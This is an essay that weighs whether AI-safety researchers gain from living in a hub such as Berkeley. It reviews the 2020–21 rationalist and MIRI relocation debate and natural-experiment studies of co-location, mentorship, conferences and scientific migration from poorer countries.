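The evidence from later arrivals is also inconclusive. Ruby cites a 2017 CFAR survey in which moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had risen. But the people who moved were probably the most committed or had just got a job there, so the survey can't show whether living there made the difference. Ruby also quotes a bleaker account from the same year, of people who came for a community and instead found everyone competing for time with a few well-connected members.

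### The debate of 2020 and 2021

People had been urging the rationalists to leave Berkeley for almost as long as they had lived there. In September 2020 mingyuan, a LessWrong user who worked at MIRI, argued in *The Problem* that the pandemic had created an unusual chance to leave. Work had gone remote, leases were ending, many group houses had already dissolved, and nobody could see their friends anyway.

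The post listed the places people usually suggested, among them New York, Canada, Oxford, Prague, Blackpool, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from". A new site had to offer long-term visas, let people live in English, and tolerate unusual ideas. Other considerations were rent, walkable streets, hospitals, schools, crime, weather, and whether the law barred unrelated adults from sharing a house. Nearly all of these criteria concerned daily life. The main exception was the ambition and curiosity in Silicon Valley, which mingyuan thought hard to find elsewhere.

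MIRI was having a similar discussion. One of its employees wrote in the comments that it was "very seriously considering" moving to another part of the United States or to another country, most likely Canada. The main candidates outside the Bay Area were New Hampshire, other places in the north-eastern United States, and the Toronto area. The staff were weighing immigration, hiring, air quality, reliable electricity and the risk of nuclear attack.

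That December, MIRI gave its fullest reasons for considering a move. Many of its researchers had spent the year living and working together in small groups in the countryside and had found "surprisingly large benefits", including faster decisions and some of the intensity of a good research retreat. MIRI wanted to keep these benefits and increasingly thought it would have to move to do so.

These researchers were co-located but outside a hub. They liked living with a few close colleagues in a quiet place, which is different from having hundreds of acquaintances in Berkeley. The evidence is thin, because MIRI had only its own staff's impressions and no comparison group. The biggest decision it credited to the faster pace was to give up the research programme it had begun in 2017, which may well have been right but is hard to count as output. Relocating staff and taking precautions against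 the virus also helped push spending above $7.4 million, when MIRI had expected about $6.8 million.

The arguments for keeping one main centre were mostly about attracting new people. A commenter on *The Problem* thought the Bay Area was a terrible place to live, but pointed out that MIRI could persuade a top programmer to move there far more easily than to Montevideo or Phoenix. Professors at Berkeley and Stanford were nearby, as were occasional LessWrong readers who might become more involved. Another commenter thought that developing new ideas required people to work hard together in one room, where they would also hear about failed experiments.

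Others wanted a second centre alongside Berkeley. This required enough people in one other place, preferably one that suited those Berkeley served badly, but it didn't require a consensus. Vaniver, who helped revive LessWrong, thought that putting every organisation in one place would help people get work done, while healthy groups near every major university would bring in more recruits. Vaniver's own history supports this view. The groundwork for the revival began in Austin, Texas, with flights to reunions and parties elsewhere, and the project took firm shape only after Vaniver moved to the Bay Area.

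A few commenters thought that gathering in one place was dangerous. A group living in a social bubble may get worse at noticing its mistakes, and if it takes over a small town, nobody can join or leave the group gradually.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, made a case for Asia in *AI risk hub in Singapore* (2020). Singaporeans who cared about the subject were leaving for London and the Bay Area, and American and British immigration rules kept out people whom MIRI might want to hire. He had suggested that MIRI move to Singapore, so that others would have a reason to stay or return. He also tried to put a number on the benefit:

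| Scenario | Probability | Guessed cut in AI risk from an Asian hub | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI comes first from Asia | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| It comes from elsewhere, but Asian awareness proves necessary | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Neither | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

Kokotajlo said he was extremely unconfident in these guesses, and he was right to be, because no evidence supports the third column. The argument about hiring is stronger and doesn't depend on the table. It was also unusual in this debate because it started with people who were not already in Berkeley.

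### Why nobody followed anybody

Six weeks after opening the discussion, mingyuan summarized it and recommended staying in the Bay Area. mingyuan considered Boston the best choice if California became unworkable, and Oxford if the whole United States did. But mingyuan disliked living in the Bay Area more than most people there did, and would probably have moved everyone to Oxford if that could be done at will.

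Each person gains from living near the others, so the best city for the whole group can be a bad one to move to alone. Suppose 301 people live in one city, and each values having every other member nearby at 1 point. Another city is nicer, and living there is worth an extra 100 points to anyone. Someone who stays has 300 points, while someone who moves alone has 100. Nobody wants to go first, even though each person would have 400 points if all 301 moved.

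Now suppose that *k* people have already moved. One more person gains by following them if 100 + *k* is greater than 300 − *k*, so *k* has to be more than 100. In general, if each person has *n* fellow members, values each one nearby at *b*, and finds the new city better by *q*, the move attracts followers only when

*k* > (*n* − *q*/*b*)/2

The cost of moving is subtracted from *q*. A cost of 60 points raises the threshold in the example from 100 to 130. A member gains by leaving without the others only when *q* is greater than *nb*, so a large community can stay for a very long time in a place that most of its members dislike.

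Disagreement about where to go makes it harder still. If 150 of the 301 go but split evenly between Boston, Toronto and New Hampshire, each mover has 100 + 49 = 149 points, ignoring the cost of moving, and would have 151 back home. If all 150 had chosen Boston, each would have 249, and everyone left behind would gain by joining them.

The pandemic lowered this barrier for a time. Living near friends mattered less when nobody could visit them, and people who had already given up their homes had less to lose by settling elsewhere. But a permanent move depends on where people expect their friends to be in five years, and most seem to have expected Berkeley to recover. When mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew, they could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire.

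One participant suggested an assurance contract, in which people promise to move only once enough others have promised too. Such a contract solves the problem of going first if people keep their word. The suggestion was modeled on the Free State Project, whose members agreed to settle in New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. The project reached that number in 2016, but years later only a few thousand had moved.

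A large employer can shift the balance in a way one person cannot, because its staff move with it. In April 2021 Scott Alexander, a blogger in the community, gave a 60% chance that a major rationalist organisation would leave the Bay Area that year. His forecasts, reprinted in *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, put 20% on MIRI going to Washington State, 20% on New England and 20% on somewhere else. The next month he reported in *Links For May* that MIRI was leaving for a small town with cheap land where it could perhaps build a campus. He also noted that several leading researchers had left OpenAI. One of them, Paul Christiano, was founding the Alignment Research Center, which set up in Berkeley.

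MIRI considered moving to Bellingham, a small city in Washington State, but dropped the plan, apparently because it found the existing community too important to leave. It was also still searching for a new research strategy, which made it a bad time to buy land. 80,000 Hours had shown that an organisation could leave the Bay Area, having arrived in 2016 and returned to Britain in 2019, but it went back to an existing hub, while MIRI would have had to start one. *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* mentions that MIRI instead helped set up a shared workspace for Redwood Research and other safety organisations, and that workspace was in Berkeley.

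## Natural experiments on bringing researchers together and moving them apart (2010–2024)

People chose to join or leave the Berkeley community, so researchers can't use their careers to separate the effect of living there from the effect of who chose to live there. From about 2010, economists studying other fields avoided this problem by using natural experiments created by events such as a ban on asbestos, a series of early deaths and a hurricane.

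Some of these events changed people's surroundings for years and others for an afternoon. This section therefore distinguishes permanent co-location, which means sharing a workplace or city for years, from temporary co-location, which means meeting for a few hours, days or weeks at a conference or on a visit. Moving to a hub provides permanent co-location, while temporary co-location needs only a travel budget and permission to enter the country. If meeting temporarily gives researchers most of what they need from each other, the case for moving is much weaker.

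### The collapse of Kodak

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) gives the best-known recent estimate of how a technology hub affects the people in it. Moretti followed 109,846 American inventors, the top tenth by number of patents, between 1971 and 2007. He divided the country into 179 urban regions and defined a cluster as all the inventors in one of five broad fields who live in the same region. In 2007 the San Francisco Bay Area had 26% of the country's computer science inventors, 867 times as many as the median region, Gainesville, Florida.

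In 1996 about half of the inventors in Rochester, New York, worked for Kodak, the leading maker of photographic film. Then digital cameras destroyed most of the demand for film. Kodak had 1,254 inventors in the city in 1997 and 204 ten years later, and the local cluster shrank by about half. Moretti studied how this affected inventors at other companies, excluding those who worked on photography because they had lost customers as well as nearby inventors. His sample was 8,215 people across the country who filed patents in both 1996 and 2007. Yearly patents by those who lived in Rochester in 1996, including any who later moved away, fell by about a fifth relative to patents by inventors elsewhere.

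A cruder comparison, which includes whoever was inventing in Rochester outside Kodak in each of those years, shows a fall of only 6 to 9%. Moretti suspects this understates the loss because other local firms hired some of the good people Kodak had laid off.

However, Rochester is only one city, and Xerox, another large employer there, was also in trouble. Moretti got a similar result from the cruder comparison when he left out Xerox's inventors. He also found that the loss remained when he left out industries that probably supplied Kodak. But a town that loses its main employer may also lose investors and new graduates, and patent records can't show how much of the damage came from having fewer people to talk to.

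Moretti then used all the cities and years to estimate a general rule:

ln *y* = α ln *S* + controls

Here *y* is the number of patents an inventor files in a year and *S* is the size of the cluster around that inventor. The controls include a constant for each person, so the estimate doesn't simply reflect abler inventors choosing bigger clusters. Moretti estimated α at 0.0676, so if a cluster grows by a factor of *k*, each inventor's output grows by a factor of *k* to the power 0.0676. Doubling the cluster raises output by about 5%, a tenfold increase raises it by about 17%, and moving from Gainesville to the Bay Area would raise a computer scientist's output by about 58%. He estimated that spreading each field's inventors evenly across the country would reduce the country's patents by about 11%.

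The general rule is now in serious doubt. In a July 2026 *American Economic Review* comment on Moretti's paper, Wiebe (2026) repeated the two tests Moretti had used to show that large clusters cause the extra patents. The first followed inventors who moved between cities, but Moretti's calculation left out the change in cluster size from moving. When Wiebe included it, he found no effect. The second used the growth of local firms in other cities to predict the size of a cluster. Because the data were sorted incorrectly, Moretti's program subtracted one city's figures from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

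Wiebe points out that the records may misplace some of the moves, which would make a real effect harder to detect, so clusters may still be useful. But Wiebe's appendix gives more reasons for caution. Patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, the reverse of Moretti's finding. Only the most prolific tenth of inventors file more patents when their cluster is larger, while the rest file slightly fewer.

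Wiebe began this work for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which relied on Moretti's paper as its main evidence about technology clusters when funding work on housing policy. In his post *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe lists ten problems, none of them with the Rochester comparison, and advises readers not to change their minds much because of the original paper. The Rochester comparison is therefore the best evidence left in Moretti's paper, though it comes from the same patent data.

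### New neighbours in Paris

Catalini (2018) studied much shorter distances in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*. The Jussieu campus in Paris, home to one of France's leading science universities, contained a great deal of asbestos, which the French government banned from public buildings after a 1996 report on how it causes cancer. Over the next 17 years, a separate agency removed the asbestos and renovated the campus section by section. It moved laboratories in five waves, often at short notice, and gave them little say in where they went.

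Catalini reconstructed where each laboratory was and matched this to 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010. He compared how often the same two laboratories published together before and after a move, using the other pairs on campus to control for general trends. Of nearly 36,000 pairs, the moves brought 383 into the same building and separated 248 that had shared one.

In a typical year, only 0.4% of pairs wrote a joint paper. Moving into the same building raised the chance by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as a 3.5-fold increase. The pairs had not been collaborating more before the move, so laboratories probably had not arranged to sit beside people they already planned to work with. But the increase only began two or more years after the move, so a three-month stay in a hub may well be too short for chance meetings to lead to joint papers.

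Before the moves, when laboratories had more influence over where they sat, those in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as those further apart. During the moves, neighbours were only 14% more likely to collaborate than other pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the earlier gap probably arose because people had sat near their existing partners. Some of those partners may also have kept working together after the agency separated them, which would have made the later gap smaller.

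Catalini distinguishes between the cost of finding a good partner (search cost) and the cost of doing the work together (execution cost). If execution costs decide who collaborates, separating two laboratories should undo the effect of bringing them together. He found no significant fall in joint work after laboratories separated, which fits the explanation that search costs matter more and that people who have already found each other can continue with visits and email. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews innovation research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes from this and other evidence that physical proximity matters a great deal for starting a relationship and much less once it exists.

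It is plausible that researchers who once worked near each other keep collaborating after they separate, but Catalini's evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. One of his estimates amounts to a fall of more than a third in joint papers after separation, though it is so imprecise that it is also consistent with no change. Separated laboratories cited less of the same literature over time and produced fewer joint papers in the most-cited quarter. Laboratories that had been brought together were more likely to write such papers, but they also wrote more that hardly anyone cited. So even if collaborations survive separation, the work may be somewhat less good.

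The new partnerships did not make the campus more collaborative overall. During the moves, laboratories did a larger share of their work alone, because they lost more collaboration with everyone else than they gained with new neighbours. Their total output of papers did not fall.

Pairs of laboratories at Jussieu were 170 metres apart on average, and even those that were separated stayed on the same campus. The study is good evidence for sharing a building, but it provides almost no evidence about sharing a city.

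### Losing colleagues, co-authors and teachers

If being near brilliant people makes researchers more productive, losing those people should make them less productive. The Nazi government created a test of this in 1933, when a law removed Jewish and politically suspect people from the civil service, which included university professors. Having one Jewish grandparent was enough to be dismissed. According to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚 [Onozuka], 2012), a Japanese review of research on the dismissals, German universities lost between 13 and 18% of their researchers within about a year. Some departments lost more than half, while others at the same university lost nobody.

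Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts in the worst-hit departments with those in departments that had escaped. Losing excellent colleagues did not make professors less productive than the others, but losing good co-authors did, whether or not the co-authors had worked at the same university. An earlier version of the study estimated that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry.

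Doctoral students suffered much more from losing the people around them. Waldinger (2010) followed about 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938, comparing those whose departments lost leading professors with those whose departments did not. If the quality of the professors fell by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a department in the top sixth and an average one, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor fell by 10 points. Waldinger's explanation is that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it.

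Waldinger's result for professors could hide a real loss, because those who stayed may have inherited equipment, assistants and promotions from colleagues the government expelled. It is also hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' view that better communication had made good colleagues less valuable to economists by the 1990s, since Waldinger found no benefit from them in the 1930s, when scientists relied on letters and trains. Perhaps economists and physicists need different things from their departments.

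The departments themselves did badly for decades. Waldinger later compared the effects of the dismissals with those of wartime bombing. According to Clarivate, a company that sells research data, he found that losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings and equipment, and the damage lasted longer. This is compatible with the finding about individual professors, because a department that loses its best scientists publishes less even if everyone who remains works as well as before. Similarly, a city could lose most of its alignment research if the researchers moved out, without the field losing any.

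*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent US life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-weighted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether they worked on the same questions as the scientist who died than on whether they worked in the same place. A press release about an earlier draft, which covered 8,220 scientists, also reported that output fell more sharply the more a collaborator's research overlapped with that of the scientist who died (Jagoda, 2008, *UC San Diego and MIT Sloan Professors Find Deaths of Superstar Scientists*).

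A star's death shows what these collaborators had been getting from the star. If the benefit had come mainly from chance meetings in the corridor, collaborators who shared that corridor should have lost much more than distant co-authors. A death is an imperfect comparison for a move, though, because someone who moves to another city can still read drafts and answer questions.

These results count against the simple case for hubs, which assumes that able people raise the productivity of whoever lives near them. Established researchers seem to benefit mostly from a few people who work on the same problems, and those people can be anywhere. The results are not evidence that beginners can do without hubs, since beginners have neither co-authors nor a reputation.

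Gathering around eminent researchers may also keep newcomers out. In a later study, Azoulay and two colleagues looked at 452 eminent scientists who died while still active in research. Inside Higher Ed reported that, after the deaths, researchers who had never collaborated with the star published 8.6% more papers in the star's subfield than in comparable subfields whose stars had lived. Many of the extra papers were highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader or had struggled to get in. Alignment is small enough that something similar could happen there, although a dominant researcher could discourage newcomers with or without a hub.

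### What a short meeting can do

Researchers can work in the same city for years without meeting. Harvard Medical School and its 17 affiliated hospitals and institutes employ 11,000 faculty members, according to a World Bank blog post. *A field experiment on search costs and the formation of scientific collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment there with about 400 researchers who were interested in a new grant. All of them came to an evening event, where the organisers assigned them at random to rooms of 28 to 43 people. The people in each room spent 90 minutes together and told each other about their research.

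Two people who had been in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. The chance rose from 0.16% to 0.28% per pair, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, which supports experiments on innovation policy. A room of 35 people contains 595 pairs, so each 90-minute session produced a little less than one extra joint application.

Random assignment gives this study the clearest causal evidence of the group, but joint applications were so rare that the true increase could be anywhere from 4 to 112%. A joint application also may not lead to a discovery. Still, the result suggests that a hub doesn't automatically introduce people to each other. These researchers already shared an employer and a city, and many potential partners still needed someone to put them in a room together.

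Cheaper flights can increase collaboration between researchers who live far apart. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020), Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé followed pairs of American university chemists before and after Southwest, a low-cost airline, began flying between their cities, and compared them with pairs whose routes had not changed. Joint work rose by 30 to 110%, depending on the method. It rose most for strong scientists who had weak colleagues at their own universities, and the new projects included more high-quality work.

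The economists still found the effect after several checks for growth that might have attracted Southwest to these cities. But the study covers people who already had university posts and could travel freely within one country, and cheap flights do little for a researcher in Lagos who can't get an American visa.

The third piece of evidence comes from the American Political Science Association's 2012 annual conference in New Orleans, which was cancelled shortly before it was due to start because of Hurricane Isaac. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Ben McQuillin used data on more than 17,000 academics to compare people due to attend with those at a similar conference in the Midwest that had gone ahead. The cancellation made a participant about 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant.

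Two of the same economists also studied the papers planned for the cancelled conference. Readers downloaded them less often than they would have if it had taken place. The drop was largest for authors who were early in their careers or at less prestigious universities, who have the most trouble getting noticed in other ways. Both studies rest on a single cancelled event, though. The participants had also already received the programme, so they could still look each other up. If that helped them, the effect of a conference is larger than the estimates.

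### Ideas from people in other fields

Researchers can learn a lot from people they never write papers with. Eamon Duede, Misha Teplitskiy, Karim Lakhani and James Evans tried to measure this influence in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2024). They asked researchers how much particular works cited in their papers had influenced them, then compared the answers with how far away the cited authors worked and how different their subjects were.

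Authors reported that work by people at their own institution had influenced them more than work by people elsewhere. The difference was largest when the colleague's subject was far from their own. This makes sense, since researchers will come across important work in their own specialty anyway, but may notice work in another field only because they know the person who did it. Unlike the other studies here, this one had no outside event that changed who worked where. Authors may also have overstated the influence of people they see every week, so the evidence is only suggestive.

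Maria Roche, Alexander Oettl and Christian Catalini had a better test in *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (2024), which studied 251 start-ups in a large American co-working building that had assigned offices at random. Start-ups were more likely to adopt web technologies that a close neighbour already used. Beyond 20 metres, firms on the same floor influenced each other no more than firms on different floors did. The effect was greatest between start-ups that socialised together but did different kinds of work. Adopting a web tool is much simpler than changing a research agenda, but the 20-metre limit is close to the 30 metres in Allen's study of engineers.

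The laboratories in Catalini's study show a similar tendency. Moving into one building increased collaboration most clearly among pairs that had previously worked on dissimilar topics, although the estimates are too rough to be sure of the difference. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, the 90-minute sessions helped people in the same specialty more. A short meeting may be enough for two people who already share a vocabulary, while people from different fields may need to meet repeatedly before they find anything to work on. Alignment researchers who want to learn from people in other fields, such as economists or neuroscientists, might therefore gain more from sharing a building with them than from moving to a city full of other alignment researchers.

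### When to move and when to visit

The studies support different arrangements for different people:

| Study | What changed | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti, Rochester | Half the city's inventors disappeared | Living in one city, though from a single case |
| Moretti, nationwide, after Wiebe's corrections | Inventors moved between smaller and larger clusters | Neither living together nor meeting |
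| Waldinger, doctoral students | Leading professors left the department | Living near good teachers |
| Waldinger, professors | Leading colleagues left the department | Neither |
| Azoulay and colleagues | A leading co-author died | Neither |
| Catalini, new neighbours | Laboratories moved into one building | Sharing a building |
| Catalini, separated laboratories | Laboratories moved to different buildings | Meeting sometimes, but weakly |
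| Roche, Oettl and Catalini | A building assigned offices at random | Sharing part of a floor |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Researchers spent 90 minutes together | Meeting sometimes |
| Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé | Flights became cheaper | Meeting sometimes |
| Campos, Leon and McQuillin | A conference did not take place | Meeting sometimes |

Duede and colleagues' survey would belong with the studies that favour sharing a workplace, if it could show cause and effect.

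None of these studies directly compares permanent and temporary co-location. The ideal experiment would send some researchers to live in a hub for three years, give others money for regular visits, and compare their work. The existing evidence shows that short meetings help, but not that they help nearly as much as living in the same place. Evidence that sharing a building helps also doesn't show that a team needs to be in a hub, because it could rent a building in almost any town.

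That leaves very little evidence for moving an experienced researcher to a large hub in particular. Even if Moretti's original rule were correct and applied to AI safety, the hub would have to be about 70 times as large as the clusters the others left to provide the one-third gain that offsets losing a quarter of researchers. Someone who is one of four safety researchers in a town would need to join about 280. A move to the Bay Area might achieve that, but someone moving from London, even to a cluster three times as large, would gain only about 8%. These estimates apply a rule about patents well beyond the evidence for it, and Wiebe's corrections give good reason to expect smaller gains.

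The students Waldinger studied lost a great deal when their teachers left, and they had no co-authors elsewhere who could replace them. This evidence comes from mathematics in the 1930s, so it can't show whether a good supervisor on a video call would have served them nearly as well. Until someone tests that, a new researcher has a better reason to move than an established one, provided there is a good supervisor where they are going.

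## What scientists from poorer countries gain by moving and lose by staying (2009–2026)

Nearly all the scientists in these natural experiments worked in rich countries, so even those who lost colleagues or moved away usually had a decent university around them. A talented student in Ethiopia or Bangladesh may not have one. To find out how much that matters, economists need to compare people of equal ability from rich and poor countries, identified before their careers begin, because a career reflects the opportunities someone had.

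### Equal scores, unequal careers

*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) found such people at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, and the organisers pay their expenses. Everyone attempts the same six new problems, each worth seven points, so two contestants with the same score in the same year have solved about as much of the test, wherever they went to school.

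The study covered all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000, and counted their mathematics papers and citations up to 2015. Olympiad scores predicted careers well. Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, and gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with a doctorate from a top ten department.

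Agarwal and Gaule then compared people who competed in the same year and got the same score, but came from countries with different income levels. The table shows how far each group fell behind participants from high-income countries, 26% of whom earned a doctorate in mathematics.

| Income of home country | Chance of a mathematics doctorate | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 points lower | 29% fewer | 43% fewer |
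| Lower middle | 10 points lower | 18% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Upper middle | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 16% fewer |

The paper gives the gaps for low-income countries as 34% and 56%, and people usually quote them that way. Those figures are differences in logarithms (−0.337 and −0.560), which overstate large percentage decreases. The first converts to 1 − *e*^(−0.337), or 29%. Even the converted figures are approximate, because the economists added one to everybody's count to include people who had published nothing.

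An equal score may not mean equal ability. Contestants from low-income countries scored about three points higher than those from rich ones, perhaps because they trained harder. If so, they may have had less raw talent than rivals with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule doubt this, since rich countries have better training camps and materials. It is also possible, though the data can't confirm or rule it out, that more contestants from poor countries saw the Olympiad as a route into a good university and never wanted to be mathematicians.

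However, the comparison leaves out everyone who never reached the contest. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medallists. Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team. If participants from low- and middle-income countries had published at the same rate as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers, but no one can make a similar estimate for talented children who were never identified.

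### Migrants and stayers

*Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) studies Olympiad contestants who emigrated. An earlier draft, *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), gives the full method. It compares medallists who were working abroad in 2016 with those still in the country they had represented, holding constant their score, year and home country. Medallists who had moved to the United States produced about 5.2 times as much as those who stayed, measured by citation-weighted papers. The figure was about 2.8 times for those in Britain and 3.2 times for those elsewhere abroad.

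The published abstract gives a larger figure, stating that migrants to the United States are "up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries". In the draft, the sixfold difference was between migrants to the United States and people who stayed at home, in their chances of being invited to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians. By citations, migrants to the United States did only about 1.6 times as well as migrants to countries other than Britain. The gap between leaving and staying was much larger than the gap between the United States and other destinations.

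It is unclear how much of this difference was caused by moving. The Olympiad score accounts for ability at about eighteen, but not for who later became more interested in research or impressed an admissions committee. The way the economists traced people also makes staying look worse than it is. They could find current jobs for only 55% of the medallists, and counted all the others as still living in their home countries. Successful academics are easy to find online, so the missing people probably published little, and some of them had surely emigrated to work in banks or software companies.

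The same problem affects the best-known number from this research, that removing constraints on immigration could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by up to 50%. This estimate concerns people like the Olympiad contestants, not all the world's scientists. The draft put the figure at 42%. In 2019 the economists surveyed 610 recent contestants, of whom 15% had gone to the United States for their first degree, 19% had gone to other countries and the rest had stayed home. If everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so, 41% of contestants would go there. The draft assumed that a migrant to the United States produces as much as 4.2 stayers, and any other migrant as much as 2.2. Every 100 contestants therefore now produce about as much as 67 + 63 + 42 = 172 stayers. With 41 in the United States, 11 in other countries and 48 at home, they would produce as much as 172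 + 24 + 48 = 244 stayers, which is 42% more.

This estimate attributes the migrants' whole advantage to migration. If half of it came from selection, the two values would fall to 2.6 and 1.6, and the gain would be about 26%. The gain would be smaller still if newcomers took university posts that other good mathematicians would have filled, as some Soviet mathematicians did in the United States in the 1990s. Even so, a gain of about a quarter would be very large for a policy that mostly involves letting students go where they want.

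### Scientists who had to leave

Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie found a better way to separate the effect of a place from the choice to live there, using the rules of the Fulbright programme, which pays for foreign students to take graduate degrees in the United States. Fulbright students must then spend at least two years in their home country before they can take an ordinary US work visa, while most other foreign graduates can try to stay.

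*The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012) paired 244 Fulbright scientists and engineers with 244 other foreign students who had earned doctorates in the same field at the same university, with the same supervisor where possible. The Fulbright graduates, who were required to return home after their studies, spent 64% of the following years in their home countries, compared with 28% for the others.

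Having to go home made a big difference to Fulbright graduates' research only if their home country was fairly poor. The next table compares them with similar graduates who were free to stay, grouped by their home country's world rank in income per person.

| Home country's income rank | All papers | Papers as first author | Papers as last author | Citations to first-author papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
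| 25th percentile | 50% fewer | 50% fewer | 82% fewer | 62% fewer |
| 50th percentile | 34% fewer | 28% fewer | 59% fewer | 34% fewer |
| 75th percentile | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 90th percentile | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These figures understate how much scientists lose by living in a poor country, because some Fulbright graduates stayed in America and about a third of the other graduates left anyway. An earlier paper, *How Important is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2008), used the visa rule to estimate the effect of location itself. It found that a scientist in a country of median income published 57% fewer papers than one in the United States. In a country at the 90th percentile of income, the loss was 8%, which could easily be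 due to chance. The version published in a journal eight years later under the same title (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) also found a large loss in low-income countries and none in high-income ones.

Fulbright students may differ from the rest in ways the pairing missed. A brilliant student from a poor country has more to lose by going back, and therefore more reason to turn down a Fulbright if a university offers money without conditions. That would exaggerate the gap for poor countries, where it is widest. Kahn and MacGarvie compared the two groups' publications at graduation and found that the Fulbright students had slightly fewer, though the difference was not significant. They warned that the true loss could be smaller than their estimate.

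Scientists who had to leave the United States for Canada or Western Europe kept publishing at about the same rate, even though the United States had most of the world's best universities. This suggests that researchers need a country with functioning, funded research much more than they need the world's biggest concentration of colleagues. A safety researcher who moves from Nairobi to Toronto may therefore gain most of what they would have gained in Berkeley.

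### Why those who stay fall behind

Every scientist in the Fulbright comparison had an American doctorate, so poor early training can't explain why those who went home to poor countries did worse. Something about working there held them back, and remote work could remove only some of the likely causes.

Money matters at two stages. The first is paying for a degree. In the 2019 survey, 66% of contestants from developing countries would have liked to study in the United States, but only 25% did. Among those who had not applied there, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason, while 11% to 15% said the same of the immigration climate. Respondents were also asked to choose between an unfunded offer from a higher-ranked university and a funded offer from a lower-ranked one. Those from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely to choose the funded offer. A scholarship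 would help an eighteen-year-old who can't afford university more than a remote research job would.

The second stage is paying for research. In many sciences, the last author of a paper is whoever runs the laboratory and raised the funds, and scientists in poorer countries lost most in last-author papers. The 2008 paper found signs of a loss in these papers even in the richest countries outside the United States. A willing employer or funder abroad can pay the salaries of a remote researcher and their assistants if local law allows it.

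A shortage of equipment must explain part of the gap in experimental science, but mathematicians need hardly any equipment and the Olympiad contestants still fell far behind. Distance should matter even less for experiments on AI models, since a researcher can use rented processors on another continent, whereas a chemist needs a spectrometer on site. The AI researcher still needs steady electricity and a good internet connection, which a laboratory abroad can't supply remotely.

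Surprisingly, scientists who left the United States wrote as large a share of their papers with their old thesis supervisor as those who stayed. But the share of their papers with any American co-author from another institution was about 26 percentage points lower, against an average of 49%, and the drop was similar in rich and poor countries. This fits Catalini's finding in Paris that people can keep an existing partnership going after they separate but meet fewer new partners. Remote work can probably preserve a relationship with a good mentor, but it does much less for a student who has never had one, unless somebody arranges an introduction.

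Scientists abroad also cited older work than those in America did, by about a year at the median, and the lag was longest in poor countries. News may have reached them more slowly because of distance, or they may have chosen slower-moving topics. The data end in 2007, and researchers in most of the world can now read new AI papers on the day they appear, so this disadvantage has probably shrunk, although they still don't hear about the experiments that failed.

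The effect of teaching loads is harder to assess, because Kahn and MacGarvie mention lighter teaching as one advantage of leading universities but did not measure teaching hours. A full-time remote research post would free a lecturer from teaching, but a remote collaboration added to an existing job would not, and it may be nearly useless to someone with four courses to teach.

Olympiad medallists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely than those from rich countries to work in a university mathematics department. They were not significantly more likely to be academics in another subject or to have a visible job in industry, so nobody knows what most of the missing mathematicians did instead. In 2021, writing for the IMF, the Olympiad economists attributed the gap in research output about equally to people who never became academics and to academics who published less.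 Their 2023 article revised this, finding that most of the difference between migrants to the United States and stayers was among people who did become academics. Better remote jobs might keep more people in research, but to close most of the gap, they would have to make existing researchers more productive.

### What the home country loses

A scientist's move abroad can benefit science but hurt the country that paid for their schooling, because they can no longer teach students, advise ministers or found laboratories there. Most foreigners who earn science and engineering doctorates at American universities are still in the United States ten years later (Kahn and MacGarvie 2013, *Do Return Requirements Increase International Knowledge Diffusion?*). Ethiopia is an extreme case, with 91% of doctorate holders born there living abroad, according to a review of research on skilled emigration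 (Batista, Han and colleagues 2025, *Brain drain or brain gain?*).

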